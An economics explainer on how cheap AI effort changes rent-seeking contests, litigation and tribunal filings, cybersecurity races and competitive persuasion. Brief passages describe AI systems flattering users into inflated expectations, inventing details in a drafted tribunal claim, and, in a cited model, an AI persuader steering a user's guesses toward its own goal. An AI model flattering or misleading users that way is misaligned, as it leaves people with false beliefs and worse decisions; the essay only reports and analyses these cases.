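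*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) traces the study of contests to the economists Gordon Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner. Tullock pointed out in 1967 that theft itself only transfers money, but the thief's time and the victim's locks are a real loss. Krueger gave rent-seeking its name in 1974 and applied the idea to firms competing for import licences. Posner assumed in 1975 that competition for a monopoly uses up all the profit the monopoly would bring. Tullock later built a model in which the loss depends on the number of contestants, and most work on contests still starts from that model.

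### Why the price of effort drops out

A council will let one trader sell ice cream in a park, and the right is worth £100 to whoever gets it. Nadia and Leo both apply, and each has a loyal agent that writes pages of evidence in support. In Tullock's model, a trader's chance of winning is that trader's share of all the pages. If Nadia's agent writes *x* pages, Leo's writes *y*, and a page costs *c* pounds, she can expect

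100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

One more page adds about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² pounds to her expected winnings, so her agent keeps writing until this falls to *c*. Leo's agent does the same sum, so both write the same number of pages. Putting *y* = *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = *c*, or *x* = 25/*c*. With *n* contestants and a prize worth *V*, the same steps give

effort of each contestant = (*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*c*)

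total spending = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*

The cost of a page affects how many pages the agents write but not what the owners spend. Each agent writes 25 pages at £1 a page and 2,500 pages at 1p a page. Each owner spends £25 either way, so together they spend half the value of the £100 prize.

If both agents stayed at 25 pages when the price fell, Nadia and Leo would each expect £49.75 instead of £25. But if Leo's agent stayed at 25, Nadia's best reply would be 475 pages, which would cost her £4.75 and win 95% of the time. The same is true for Leo's agent if Nadia's stays at 25. Only the share of pages matters, so when both agents add the same number of pages, their chances of winning don't change.

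If nobody values the pages themselves, the *n* contestants together keep *V*/*n* when they could have kept *V*, so the price of anarchy is *n*.

Economists find the same pattern in quite different models. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, study signalling, in which people take actions that require effort or money to show a quality others can't see, such as getting a difficult degree to impress employers. They calculate what share of the benefit of being recognised is used up by the signalling itself. Under standard assumptions about costs, making the signal easier or harder for everyone does not change this share, which is exactly half in the textbook case.

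The share lost depends partly on how much easier signalling is for stronger candidates. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, it is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived ability and σ measures how steeply the cost falls with real ability. If both are 1 and AI then helps weaker candidates enough to cut σ to 0.25, the share lost rises from 50% to 80%, because strong candidates have to do much more to stand out.

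### Trying again and again

An agent can also make many attempts and submit only the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses a contest in which each attempt costs the same and produces a result of random quality, and the best submission wins. If attempts are unlimited, each of the *N* players continues until they get a result in the top *Nc*/*W* of the quality distribution, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *W* is the prize.

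Suppose two players compete for a £100 prize and each try costs £1. Each player keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 tries and costs £50 on average. If a try costs 1p, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 0.02%, which takes 5,000 tries on average and again costs £50. Two players are enough for total spending to equal the prize, whereas in Tullock's contest two players spend half of it.

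With a limit on tries, though, players spend less when tries are cheaper, because they cannot use the saving to make more of them. For example, if each player may make at most ten tries and submit the best one, each spends about £8 when a try costs £1 and about 10p when it costs 1p.

The tries may not all be wasted, since a sponsor looking for a new drug or a better design wants a good winning entry. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that a sponsor should invite only two players if tries are unlimited. If tries are limited and a few results are far better than the rest, inviting more players is better.

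### Changes that raise or lower the waste

More people can be drawn into a contest when agents are cheap. Suppose anybody may apply to run the ice-cream stall, but entering costs a fixed amount on top of the pages. After paying for pages, each of *n* applicants expects 100/*n*² pounds, so people keep applying until this falls to the cost of entry. If entry costs £4, five people apply, and together they spend £20 on entering and £80 on pages. If entry costs 4p, fifty apply, and they spend £2 on entering and £98 on pages. In both cases the applicants' total spending equals the value of the prize, but in the second case fifty people have worked for it instead of five.

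Agents also change how costs rise with effort. A human writer tires over the day, so costs rise faster than the number of pages. If the cost rises with the square of the number of pages, Nadia and Leo spend £25 between them. An agent's last page costs the same as its first, so with agents the total is £50 again.

Human time can also put a hard limit on effort. Suppose Nadia and Leo can each write at most ten pages by hand, at £1 a page. Both write ten and spend £20 in total. With agents that can write any number of pages at 1p each, they spend £50 in total, so the waste more than doubles even though each page is a hundred times cheaper.

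Total spending also depends on how sensitive the judge is to effort. Suppose that Nadia's chance of winning is *x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ), where *r* measures how strongly a lead in pages counts. Total spending is then *r* times what it was before, so two traders spend £50 when *r* is 1 and the whole £100 when *r* is 2. As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the larger effort always wins. The contestants then vary their effort unpredictably and on average still spend the whole prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) shows that organisers who want as much effort as possible can do best by picking the contests that leave contestants the least surplus, even when they have to compete for contestants. This applies to a firm that benefits from its staff's work, but not to a council that has no use for the pages.

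Waste also depends on whether contestants can see each other's work before they act. If three traders submit their pages at the same time, they spend £67 in total. If they file in turn and each sees the earlier files, Hinnosaar's method gives a total of £79, with the first spending £36, the second £26 and the third £17. Early filers write more to discourage later ones, but the later ones do not cut back by as much. Five contestants moving in sequence spend more in total than 24 moving at once. Each contestant in this model moves only once, but AI agents could respond to each other repeatedly.

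In a contest with several rounds, falling behind can discourage effort. In a best-of-three version of Nadia and Leo's contest, each spends about £16 on the first round. If Nadia wins it, she spends £14 on the second and Leo spends less than £5, because he would have to win two more rounds. Total spending averages £64, more than the £50 of a single round but well short of the £100 prize. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that, however many rounds such a series has, total spending stays below a limit that is less than the prize. Total spending can come close to the whole prize if contestants can always overturn a lead, for example when winning requires a long run of consecutive victories.

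### Does the result survive a different contest?

In Tullock's formula, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the contestants' efforts. If the prize is fixed and each unit of effort takes proportionally fewer resources for everyone, contestants exert more effort and use the same total resources. Under other rules, that total can rise or fall.

Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, describe contests with very many entrants, such as applications for research grants, in which everyone whose performance is above a cutoff wins. In one version, performance is effort plus luck. If everyone's effort rises by the same amount, the cutoff rises by that amount too, and nobody's chance of winning changes. Suppose an extra point of effort by one entrant raises that entrant's chance of a £100 prize by one percentage point, and *x* points cost *x*²/40 pounds. Each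 entrant produces 20 points at a cost of £10. If AI halves the cost of any given number of points, each produces 40 points at a cost of £20 and has the same chance of winning as before.

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) uses a rule in which extra effort can stop being useful. In a simple case of the formula, Nadia's first page raises her chance of winning by about two percentage points, each later page adds less, and the fiftieth adds almost nothing. At £1 a page, she and Leo each write 25 pages and spend £25. At 1p a page, each writes about 50 pages but spends only about 50p.

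It is reasonable to expect nearly free effort to end the waste where extra effort soon stops helping, as it might when an official only needs to check that an application is complete. There is much less reason to expect this where judges compare rivals with each other, because one rival's extra work gives the others a reason to do more.

### When only one side's effort becomes cheap

Suppose a page costs Nadia 10p and Leo £1. Each agent still writes until the value of one more page equals its cost, so Nadia's agent writes ten times as many pages as Leo's. The owners therefore each spend £8.26, but Nadia wins 10 times in 11.

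| Leo's cost per page divided by Nadia's | Nadia's chance of winning | Total spending | Nadia's payoff | Leo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | £50.00 | £25.00 | £25.00 |
| 2 | 67% | £44.44 | £44.44 | £11.11 |
| 10 | 91% | £16.53 | £82.64 | £0.83 |
| 100 | 99% | £1.96 | £98.03 | £0.01 |

Spending falls because Leo has little reason to compete and Nadia needs little effort to beat him. When effort becomes cheap for only one side, the prize shifts to that side and less is wasted. If Leo then gets an equally good agent, he gains £24 and the total waste returns to £50. If welfare is measured as the sum of payoffs, the most lopsided contest therefore ranks highest, even though Leo has almost no influence over who gets the stall. In this contest, Kulveit's fear about a citizen with a cheap AI model facing a corporation with an expensive one is mainly a problem of who wins, rather than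 of waste.

A trader who values the prize ten times as highly has the same advantage as one whose effort costs a tenth as much. When traders differ in how much they value the prize, the contest is useful because the right usually goes to the person who values it more. But if the difference comes only from their agents, the council learns nothing from the result about who would run the better stall.

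A technical advantage may also shift as both sides invest. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which attackers and defenders of computer systems both buy AI tools. It uses the ratio of the insecurity added by one more unit of attacking AI to the insecurity removed by one more unit of defending AI. A ratio below 1 favours the defender.

Suppose that one unit of attacking AI makes attacks 10% stronger and the first unit of defending AI makes defences 20% stronger. The ratio of the attacker's gain to the defender's then starts at 0.5. Five units of defending AI double the strength of the defences, so a sixth would strengthen them by only 10%. If each attacking unit also makes the defender's AI tools 5% less effective, the formula in *The Adversarial Discount* gives a ratio of 1.25 at that point, so the next unit of AI helps the attacker more than the defender. The loss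 from weakened tools grows as the defender invests more, because each attacking unit then weakens more AI.

### Shifting from making to taking

The prize in these contests is fixed, but in an economy people can use the same staff and machines either to produce something or to capture what others produce, and better technology helps with both. In *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, Glode and Ordoñez (2024) study how firms divide their resources between the two as technology improves. Their examples of capture include suing wealthy defendants, lobbying officials and imitating a rival's inventions. They repeat Tullock's description of such activity as "a negative-sum game", since the transfer only moves wealth, while the resources used to get it could have gone into production.

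In the model, two firms each divide a budget between producing and capturing. A firm keeps the part of its output that its rival fails to capture, and adds what it captures from the rival. At the best split, moving one more employee from production to capture would make no difference:

(extra output) × (share the firm keeps) = (rival's output) × (extra share captured)

If both firms become twice as productive, both sides of this equation double. The split of staff between producing and capturing does not change, because each firm gains more from producing but its rival also has more to capture. If both become better at capturing, the left side falls, because each firm keeps less of what it makes, and the right side rises, so both firms move staff from producing to capturing. Progress that improves both activities therefore moves resources towards capture, even if it improves production much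 more.

Glode and Ordoñez illustrate this with a budget of 25 units, which could be 25 employees, and technology that improves both activities equally. Solving their equations at several levels of technology, where 1 is the highest they consider, gives:

| Level of technology | Employees who produce | Output per firm | Output if nobody captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 13.0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
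| 0.75 | 9.7 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 5.0 | 0.817 | 0.942 |
| 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.808 | 0.962 |

At first, improvements raise output almost as fast as they would if nobody captured anything. Near the top, so few people still produce that a further improvement lowers output. Firms also bid more for staff. At a level of 0.5, a firm would pay nearly twice as much for one more employee as that person would add to output if everyone produced.

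These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of its size. Output falls only slightly, and only at the top of the range, while staff shift towards capture throughout the range. Glode and Ordoñez apply the model to high-frequency trading, where firms with very fast computers make it easier for others to trade but also exploit slower traders' orders.

The prediction can also reverse when what a firm captures does not depend on its rival's output, as when firms lobby for a subsidy of fixed size. If technology then improves production more than lobbying, firms move staff into production. Glode and Ordoñez think this case is less realistic for most rent-seeking, since there is usually more to take when others produce more. They conclude that governments should make capture less profitable, for example by taxing it or strengthening property rights, because subsidizing productive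 technology also increases the amount worth capturing.

### What stays scarce

Even at a penny a page, agents use more computing power when they write 5,000 pages instead of 50. Suppose the two traders' agents can get only enough computing power for 500 pages. Their owners want more than that at a penny each, so the price rises to 10p a page, where they want exactly 500. They still spend £50, which goes to whoever owns the computers. Everyone else loses whatever those computers could have been doing instead. Firms can also race to build computing capacity. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the current building boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that firms invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

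Judging the contest also costs money. If the council's official takes two minutes to read a page and is paid £20 an hour, reading 50 pages costs about £33. Reading 5,000 pages costs over £3,300, 33 times what the stall is worth. The traders don't account for this cost. The official could skim, which would make the result less sensitive to effort. If *r* fell to 0.5, the traders would spend £25 between them instead of £50, but the official would be less likely to choose the better application.

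The official could also hand the reading to an AI system. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) studies this problem in peer review. Authors polish their papers to get ahead of each other, and in equilibrium the polishing cancels out. AI also lets reviewers produce plausible reviews without doing the work, so an editor has to consider both how well the process picks good papers and how much authors waste on polish.

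A contest can fail to identify the best contestant when good entries take little effort to produce and judges see only the finished work. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) separates creative effort, which pays off more for people with more expertise, from routine effort, which AI makes more productive for everyone. Suppose an hour of creative work adds 10 points to an expert's entry and 6 to a beginner's, while an hour of routine work adds 4 to anyone's. Both do creative work, and the expert's entry is better. If AI raises routine work to 8 points an hour, the beginner switches to it, but the expert's entry is still better. At 12 points, both do routine work, and their entries are equally good.

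To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to identify techniques in nearly 1,500 programs that people had submitted to Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, used about the same number of routine ones, and scored about 4% higher. The competitions took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the results support the prediction for weak AI but don't test whether strong AI makes the entries indistinguishable.

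Qiu and colleagues recommend setting tasks that need more creative work and giving top performers a larger share of the reward. The first remedy relies on their assumption that AI raises only routine productivity. If AI also did most of the creative work, changing the task would not separate experts from beginners. The second increases creative effort in their model, but how an organiser divides the money among the higher ranks makes no difference in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest.

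An equal improvement in everyone's productivity can also leave contestants worse off, even though they produce more. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models aspiring doctoral students who work as research assistants and compete for a fixed number of places. When AI makes all of them more productive, more of them can show strong results, so a given result brings a smaller chance of a place.

### Rules that reduce the waste

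If the council charged 99p for each page, on top of the 1p it costs to write, each trader's agent would go back to writing 25 pages. Each trader would still pay £25, but £24.75 of that would go to the council, and the two traders together would spend only 50p on writing. The official would have 50 pages to read instead of 5,000. Nadia's and Leo's payoffs would stay at £25, so they would benefit only if the council spent the money on something they value.

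A charge also brings unequal sides' chances of winning closer together. If a page costs Nadia 10p and Leo £1, a charge of 90p a page raises their costs to £1 and £1.90, and Nadia's chance of winning falls from 91% to 66%.

A ten-page limit would leave the traders with more money. At 1p a page, each would spend 10p and expect £49.90. If Nadia's pages cost 10p and Leo's cost £1, both would write ten pages and Leo would win half the time. But the council can't count drafts, so Nadia's agent could write thousands of versions and submit the best ten pages. That would bring back the search contest, in which two players use up the whole prize.

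A lottery between Nadia and Leo would remove any reason to write pages, and each would expect £50. The lottery would also need a limit on entries. If a ticket costs 4p and anyone may have as many as they like, people will keep entering until there are 2,500 tickets, at a total cost of £100. Allowing one ticket per person solves this if the council can check that each entrant is a different person. A lottery also takes no account of who would run the stall best. Frankel and Kartik make a similar comparison for hiring, and find that letting candidates prove themselves is worth the waste if they differ enough in ability.

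Dividing the prize more evenly also helps. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest with unlimited tries, contestants spend everything they could win above what the last-placed contestant receives. If two contestants split the £100 as £70 and £30, they spend £40 in total instead of £100. The council could also charge the winner £80 for the right to run the stall. The prize would then be worth £20, and Nadia and Leo would spend £10 competing for it. Keeping each application secret until the deadline would stop early filers from trying to discourage later ones.

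Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, propose taxing the manipulation of information, but in their model the tax can reduce manipulation only temporarily. AI makes information clearer by a fixed amount in each period and manipulation makes it murkier, so conditions settle only when the two effects cancel out. The long-run amount of manipulation therefore equals the improvement per period divided by the damage done by each unit of manipulation. The tax does not appear in that formula, so it cannot change the long-run amount. A rule that made each act of manipulation less harmful would even raise that amount, because it would take more manipulation to cancel the same improvement.

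## Where has cheap AI effort already changed a contest?

Courts, tribunals and government offices have been receiving AI-written documents since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some have kept count. These counts can show that people are putting in more effort, but not that they are spending more or that different people are winning. In Tullock's contest, when pages get cheaper for both sides, both produce more of them, but total spending and each side's chance of winning stay the same. The fullest records come from litigation, and economists also have a model of how cheaper effort should affect it.

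### Why cheaper lawyers can mean fewer settlements

Unlike Nadia and Leo, the two sides in a lawsuit can agree to settle. *AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) applies a standard model of that decision to AI. Suppose Quincy's van has exploded, and he blames Genevieve, the dealer who sold it to him. Winning in court would bring him £100,000. He thinks his chance of winning is 70%, Genevieve thinks it is 50%, and a trial would cost each of them £15,000. Quincy expects to gain £55,000 from a trial (£70,000 − £15,000) and Genevieve expects to lose £65,000 (£50,000 + £15,000), so both would prefer a settlement between those amounts.

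If AI cuts the cost of a trial to £5,000 a side, Quincy expects to gain £65,000 and Genevieve expects to lose only £55,000. No payment suits both, so they go to court. In general, a settlement is possible only if

Quincy's costs + Genevieve's costs ≥ (his estimate − her estimate) × value of the claim

The right-hand side is £20,000 here, so settlement fails once a trial costs less than £10,000 a side. Thompson assumes that settling is free, so the parties spend nothing when a trial costs £10,000 each, and almost £20,000 between them when it costs slightly less. Below that point, their bill shrinks as trials get cheaper, much as the neighbours' losses did at the council office. If the loser pays both sides' costs, as in England, the range for a deal is narrower (£61,000 to £65,000 when a trial costs £15,000 a side) and disappears at £12,500 a side.

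AI could also change what the parties believe. Two people who agree about the odds can always settle, so accurate forecasts of verdicts would help. A flattering assistant would make settlement harder. If it convinced Quincy that his chance of winning was 90%, he would want at least £75,000, and there would be no deal even at the old costs.

Thompson also considers people who file hopeless claims to get a settlement. A defendant who can't tell good claims from bad ones will pay up to the cost of defending the case, so a hopeless claim is worth filing if it costs less to file than to defend. Suppose filing costs £600 and defending costs £500. If AI cuts these to £100 and £400, the claim becomes worth filing. Such claims would become rarer if AI cut the cost of defending more than the cost of filing.

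More trials might also do some good. Thompson expects cheaper litigation to speed up the replacement of bad legal rules, particularly in accident law, because the people they harm have the most reason to challenge them. Where people have contracts, the effect on the number of trials is uncertain, because AI can also help them write clearer ones.

### American federal courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal year 2025 the share was 16.8%, and there were 41,490 such cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, mostly in simpler kinds of case such as civil rights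 and consumer credit. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers had filed 29,323 suits in 2026 by May, more than in all of 2023.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those filed in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* treats these complaints as the study's central data and objects that AI does not explain all the growth in filings. But the evidence for that growth is the courts' own records of millions of cases. Shah and Levy accept that these records can't prove what caused the growth, because everyone gained access to the new tools at once. An older trend is an unlikely explanation, since Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers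 was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

The predicted fall in settlements has not appeared. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, about 20% settled before ChatGPT and 23% afterwards. This is a weak test of Thompson's model because the model compares the same dispute at two prices, and many of the recent disputes might never have reached a court before ChatGPT. The figures also leave out slower cases.

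The records show both sides working harder, as contest theory predicts. Shah and Levy counted entries in the docket, a court's running log of filings and orders, during the first 180 days of each case. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries, up from 16.9, and cases with lawyers averaged 22.5, up from 18.2. These counts don't show whether the parties spend more. If an entry now costs a self-represented litigant 28% less, total spending would be about the same even with 38% more entries.

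The courts' burden has grown. Each court was handling about two and a half times as many early entries from self-represented cases, and only Congress can add judges. Even so, these cases were not taking longer to finish.

AI has not visibly changed who wins, either. Self-represented litigants won under 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson looked at complaints that plaintiffs had written freely instead of on a court form, and flagged those with signs of AI prose, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Among the few cases that reached a clear judgment, flagged plaintiffs won 6.4% and the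 others 8.4%, a gap that could easily be chance.

In Tullock's formula, an extra page always improves the odds of winning. These cases look more like the contests in which extra effort soon stops helping, because more citations are unlikely to persuade a judge who finds no valid claim. The dismissal figures don't show that AI harms plaintiffs, since people with weaker cases may use it more.

### An Australian workplace tribunal

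Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, have risen even more steeply. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), the Commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, only 36 fewer than in the whole of the previous year, which was itself a record. It expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. As part of this growth, claims for unfair dismissal rose by 41% and one category of claims about workplace rights rose by 135%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026).

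Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, blames AI mainly because the rise began around the time ChatGPT appeared. Later research partly supports this. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early findings suggesting that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and workplace-rights cases used AI. Some of them would have applied anyway, so that figure doesn't measure how much growth AI caused.

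The Commission's full research report, summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2026), describes how AI could lead to more claims. AI makes applying less tiring and upsetting, so fewer people give up halfway. It also assesses applicants' prospects and points those who can't claim unfair dismissal towards a different kind of claim. Flattering or invented answers may raise applicants' expectations. When Hatcher tried ChatGPT himself, it wrote an unfair-dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, but it made up parts of the story and suggested how much compensation to expect, iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports.

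Easier entry has therefore brought in more entrants, as the contest models predict. Each extra claim makes the queue longer, as an extra agent did at the council office, but it doesn't lower anyone else's chance of winning, because these applicants aren't competing for one prize.

As part of its response, the Commission is building an AI tool to help staff check workplace agreements and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. From 20 October 2026, applicants who use AI will have to disclose it and check the result, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. Checking adds a small burden to each claim, as the charge per page did in the ice-cream contest. Careless applicants can avoid this burden until somebody reads what they sent.

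### The case for letting more people in

All these figures include people who could not previously have taken part. In Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*, Hatcher himself calls it "a win in terms of access to justice" when a tool tells a dismissed worker that the tribunal exists and that claims must be in within three weeks. The Georgetown response objects to describing self-represented people as a burden on the courts when AI is the one kind of help they can afford.

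Cohen-Sasson's data give this view some support. Plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample filed 79.4% of the complaints with the marks of AI prose and 70.2% of the others, so a few serial litigants can't account for the AI-marked complaints. If the success rate holds steady while filings double, twice as many people succeed. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

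But dismissals of such cases also rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, and many defendants will have paid to answer them. The poorest plaintiffs have not been the main beneficiaries. The number of self-represented plaintiffs whose fees the court waived grew by roughly a third, but their share of all self-represented plaintiffs fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting more justice in substance.

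How much of this effort counts as waste depends on what the claimants are already owed. The ice-cream traders were competing for a right that neither had yet, but a worker who recovers unpaid wages is enforcing a debt. The prospect of such claims may also persuade other employers to pay on time, a benefit that Tullock's accounting leaves out.

Hoffman's *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* describes customers and firms beginning to use bots to fight each other over contract terms. Customers who could never afford lawyers can now send legal letters for almost nothing. Hoffman suspects that AI companies are selling computing power below cost, and expects firms to regain the upper hand when prices rise. In Tullock's formula, a price rise that affects both sides equally doesn't change either side's chance of winning. But customers would lose ground if firms paid less than they did for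 the same work, or if a £30 refund were no longer worth the cost of arguing.

### Comments, objections and submissions

People could flood a public office with messages before language models existed. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* gives the example of the US telecoms regulator's 2017 request for comments on internet rules. Broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. Officials can easily dismiss a million near-identical messages and read the few specific ones. AI weakens that defence because it can make every message specific.

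The same essay cites a 2025 estimate that people used AI for a fifth of public submissions to the US consumer finance regulator. The estimate doesn't show whether the total number of submissions grew or whether any rule changed as a result.

Some councils in England are adopting AI for planning decisions partly because residents use it to write objections, according to *The token race*, an Unpredictable Patterns essay that draws on a *Financial Times* report of May 2026. The essay predicts that each side will keep adding computing power to match the other. It also describes a hypothetical race between tax officials and companies, in which large companies can match the officials' scrutiny and both sides hold back, while small companies can't and become the natural targets. The tax race is unequal in the same way as the contest between Nadia and Leo, but so far it is a forecast.

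Sometimes the judge stops accepting entries. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily closed to new ones, as Shah and Levy recount. The surge did change the result for the magazine's writers, since nobody could win a place during the closure, including those who wrote every word themselves. Employers who receive several times as many job applications as before, the pattern Shahidi and colleagues mentioned, can't close for long if they need staff.

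### Attackers and defenders

Computer security is a contest without a judge, and *The Adversarial Discount* models the chance of a break-in as the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. In this model, when AI tools were expensive to adopt, attackers used them only against defenders with enough AI to be worth wearing down. Now that adoption costs almost nothing, attackers use AI whatever the defender does.

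The ratio of the attacker's gain from one more unit of AI to the defender's was 0.5 at the start of the earlier example, which favoured the defender. But that example had only one way in. A company has many, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If its capacity to follow up warnings is fixed and it spreads that capacity over *N* of them, the starting ratio becomes

0.5 × *N* / (1 + *g*(*N* − 1))

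Here *g* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning in one place helps the company spot trouble in the others. With ten ways in, the ratio is:

| How far warnings carry over (*g*) | Starting ratio | Whose next unit of AI does more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | the attacker's |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | the attacker's |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | the defender's |
| 1 | 0.5 | the defender's |

When warnings carry over fully, the number of ways in makes no difference. An attack that moves through several systems also leaves more clues for a company that connects them, which may push attackers towards simpler methods.

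A ratio below 1 doesn't mean the defender is winning, because the ratio leaves out what a unit of AI costs and how much each side already has. The model also contains no data, so it cannot show which side AI has helped in practice.

The paper does suggest two possible sources of waste, though it argues for them from standard economic reasoning and does not derive them from its equations. Stronger private defences protect a company partly by diverting attackers to other companies, so companies together may spend too much on them. Companies may also share too few warnings, because a company that reports a new kind of attack bears the burden of reporting it while others get most of the benefit.

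## What happens when opposing sides send AI persuaders to one audience?

The official who chose between Nadia and Leo had thousands of pages to read, which count as waste in the contest models. But rival sides' evidence can also inform an audience. Adversarial courts, free-speech law and limits on media ownership rely partly on this idea, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica note in their talk *Competition in persuasion*. Economists use models of persuasion to study when the idea holds. In these models, each persuader cares only about its own side's goals, as an intent-aligned AI persuader would.

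### One prosecutor and a rational judge

In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs correctly from the evidence the sender chooses to show her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains the model with a trial. A judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

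If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, or 30 guilty and 30 innocent people in every 100. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, so she puts each of these 60 people's chance of guilt at 50% and convicts them all.

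Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30% chance of guilt she started with. They do, because she is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%. The prosecutor gains by making her no surer of guilt than a conviction requires. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100 (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

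*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to an AI system that knows the answers to many yes-or-no questions. The user tries to guess the answers correctly, while the system tries to get the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the user does no better than without the system. If they are related, the system can't always mislead the user on every question at once as much as would best serve its goal. The user may then get up to 1.5 times as many right, though the largest gain in the paper's examples is about 26%.

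### Adding the defence

Now suppose a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal can also order investigations. Alone, the defence would present nothing, since the judge acquits by default. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) analyses the case where both sides choose their investigations at the same time. Each side can add to what the other reveals but can't take it back, so an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when neither side would gain by revealing more at any belief the judge might reach.

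| Judge's belief in guilt | Would the prosecutor gain by revealing more? | Would the defence gain by revealing more? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no, she is already certain | no, she is already certain |
| above 0% but below 50% | yes, she would convict some of these defendants | no, she already acquits |
| 50% or more but below 100% | no, she already convicts | yes, she would acquit some of these defendants |
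| 100% | no, she is already certain | no, she is already certain |

Only certainty passes both tests. The judge therefore learns the truth, an outcome called full revelation, and every verdict is right.

An example in which the sides take turns shows why they can't stop earlier. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge thinks each of 60 defendants is 50% likely to be guilty. The defence can order a test that proves the guilt of just one of them. Of the 59 left, 29 are guilty, so the chance of guilt falls to 49% and the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can answer by proving one of them innocent, which brings the chance of guilt for the rest back to 50%, and she convicts them. Each reply makes her certain about one more defendant, and neither side wants to stop while she is still unsure about anyone.

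Full revelation is an equilibrium whenever there are at least two senders, even if all of them would rather reveal nothing, because once one sender reveals everything, the others can't hide anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this prediction is unappealing when senders have the same aims, and suggest that the least revealing equilibrium may then be more natural. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) uses neural networks to search for approximate equilibria, and finds some that the players prefer to full revelation.

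### A test with students

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports an experiment that tested a simple version with 197 students. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls. The receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned money if the receiver guessed red. The sender could choose a perfect detector, no detector, or a noisy one that reported one blue ball in five as red. In some sessions, a second sender, who earned money if the receiver guessed blue, saw the first sender's choice and result and then chose a detector too.

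A receiver who made the best use of the evidence would have been right 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. The theory predicts 86% with one sender using these detectors and 100% with two. About three-quarters of the gain from competition came from the second sender's evidence, and only a quarter from more honest first senders. First senders who faced a rival still chose the noisy detector more often than any other. Their payoffs were about the same as with the perfect detector, because second senders and receivers did not always respond in ways that would have punished the noisy one. AI persuaders that made fewer mistakes than the students might bring the result closer to full revelation.

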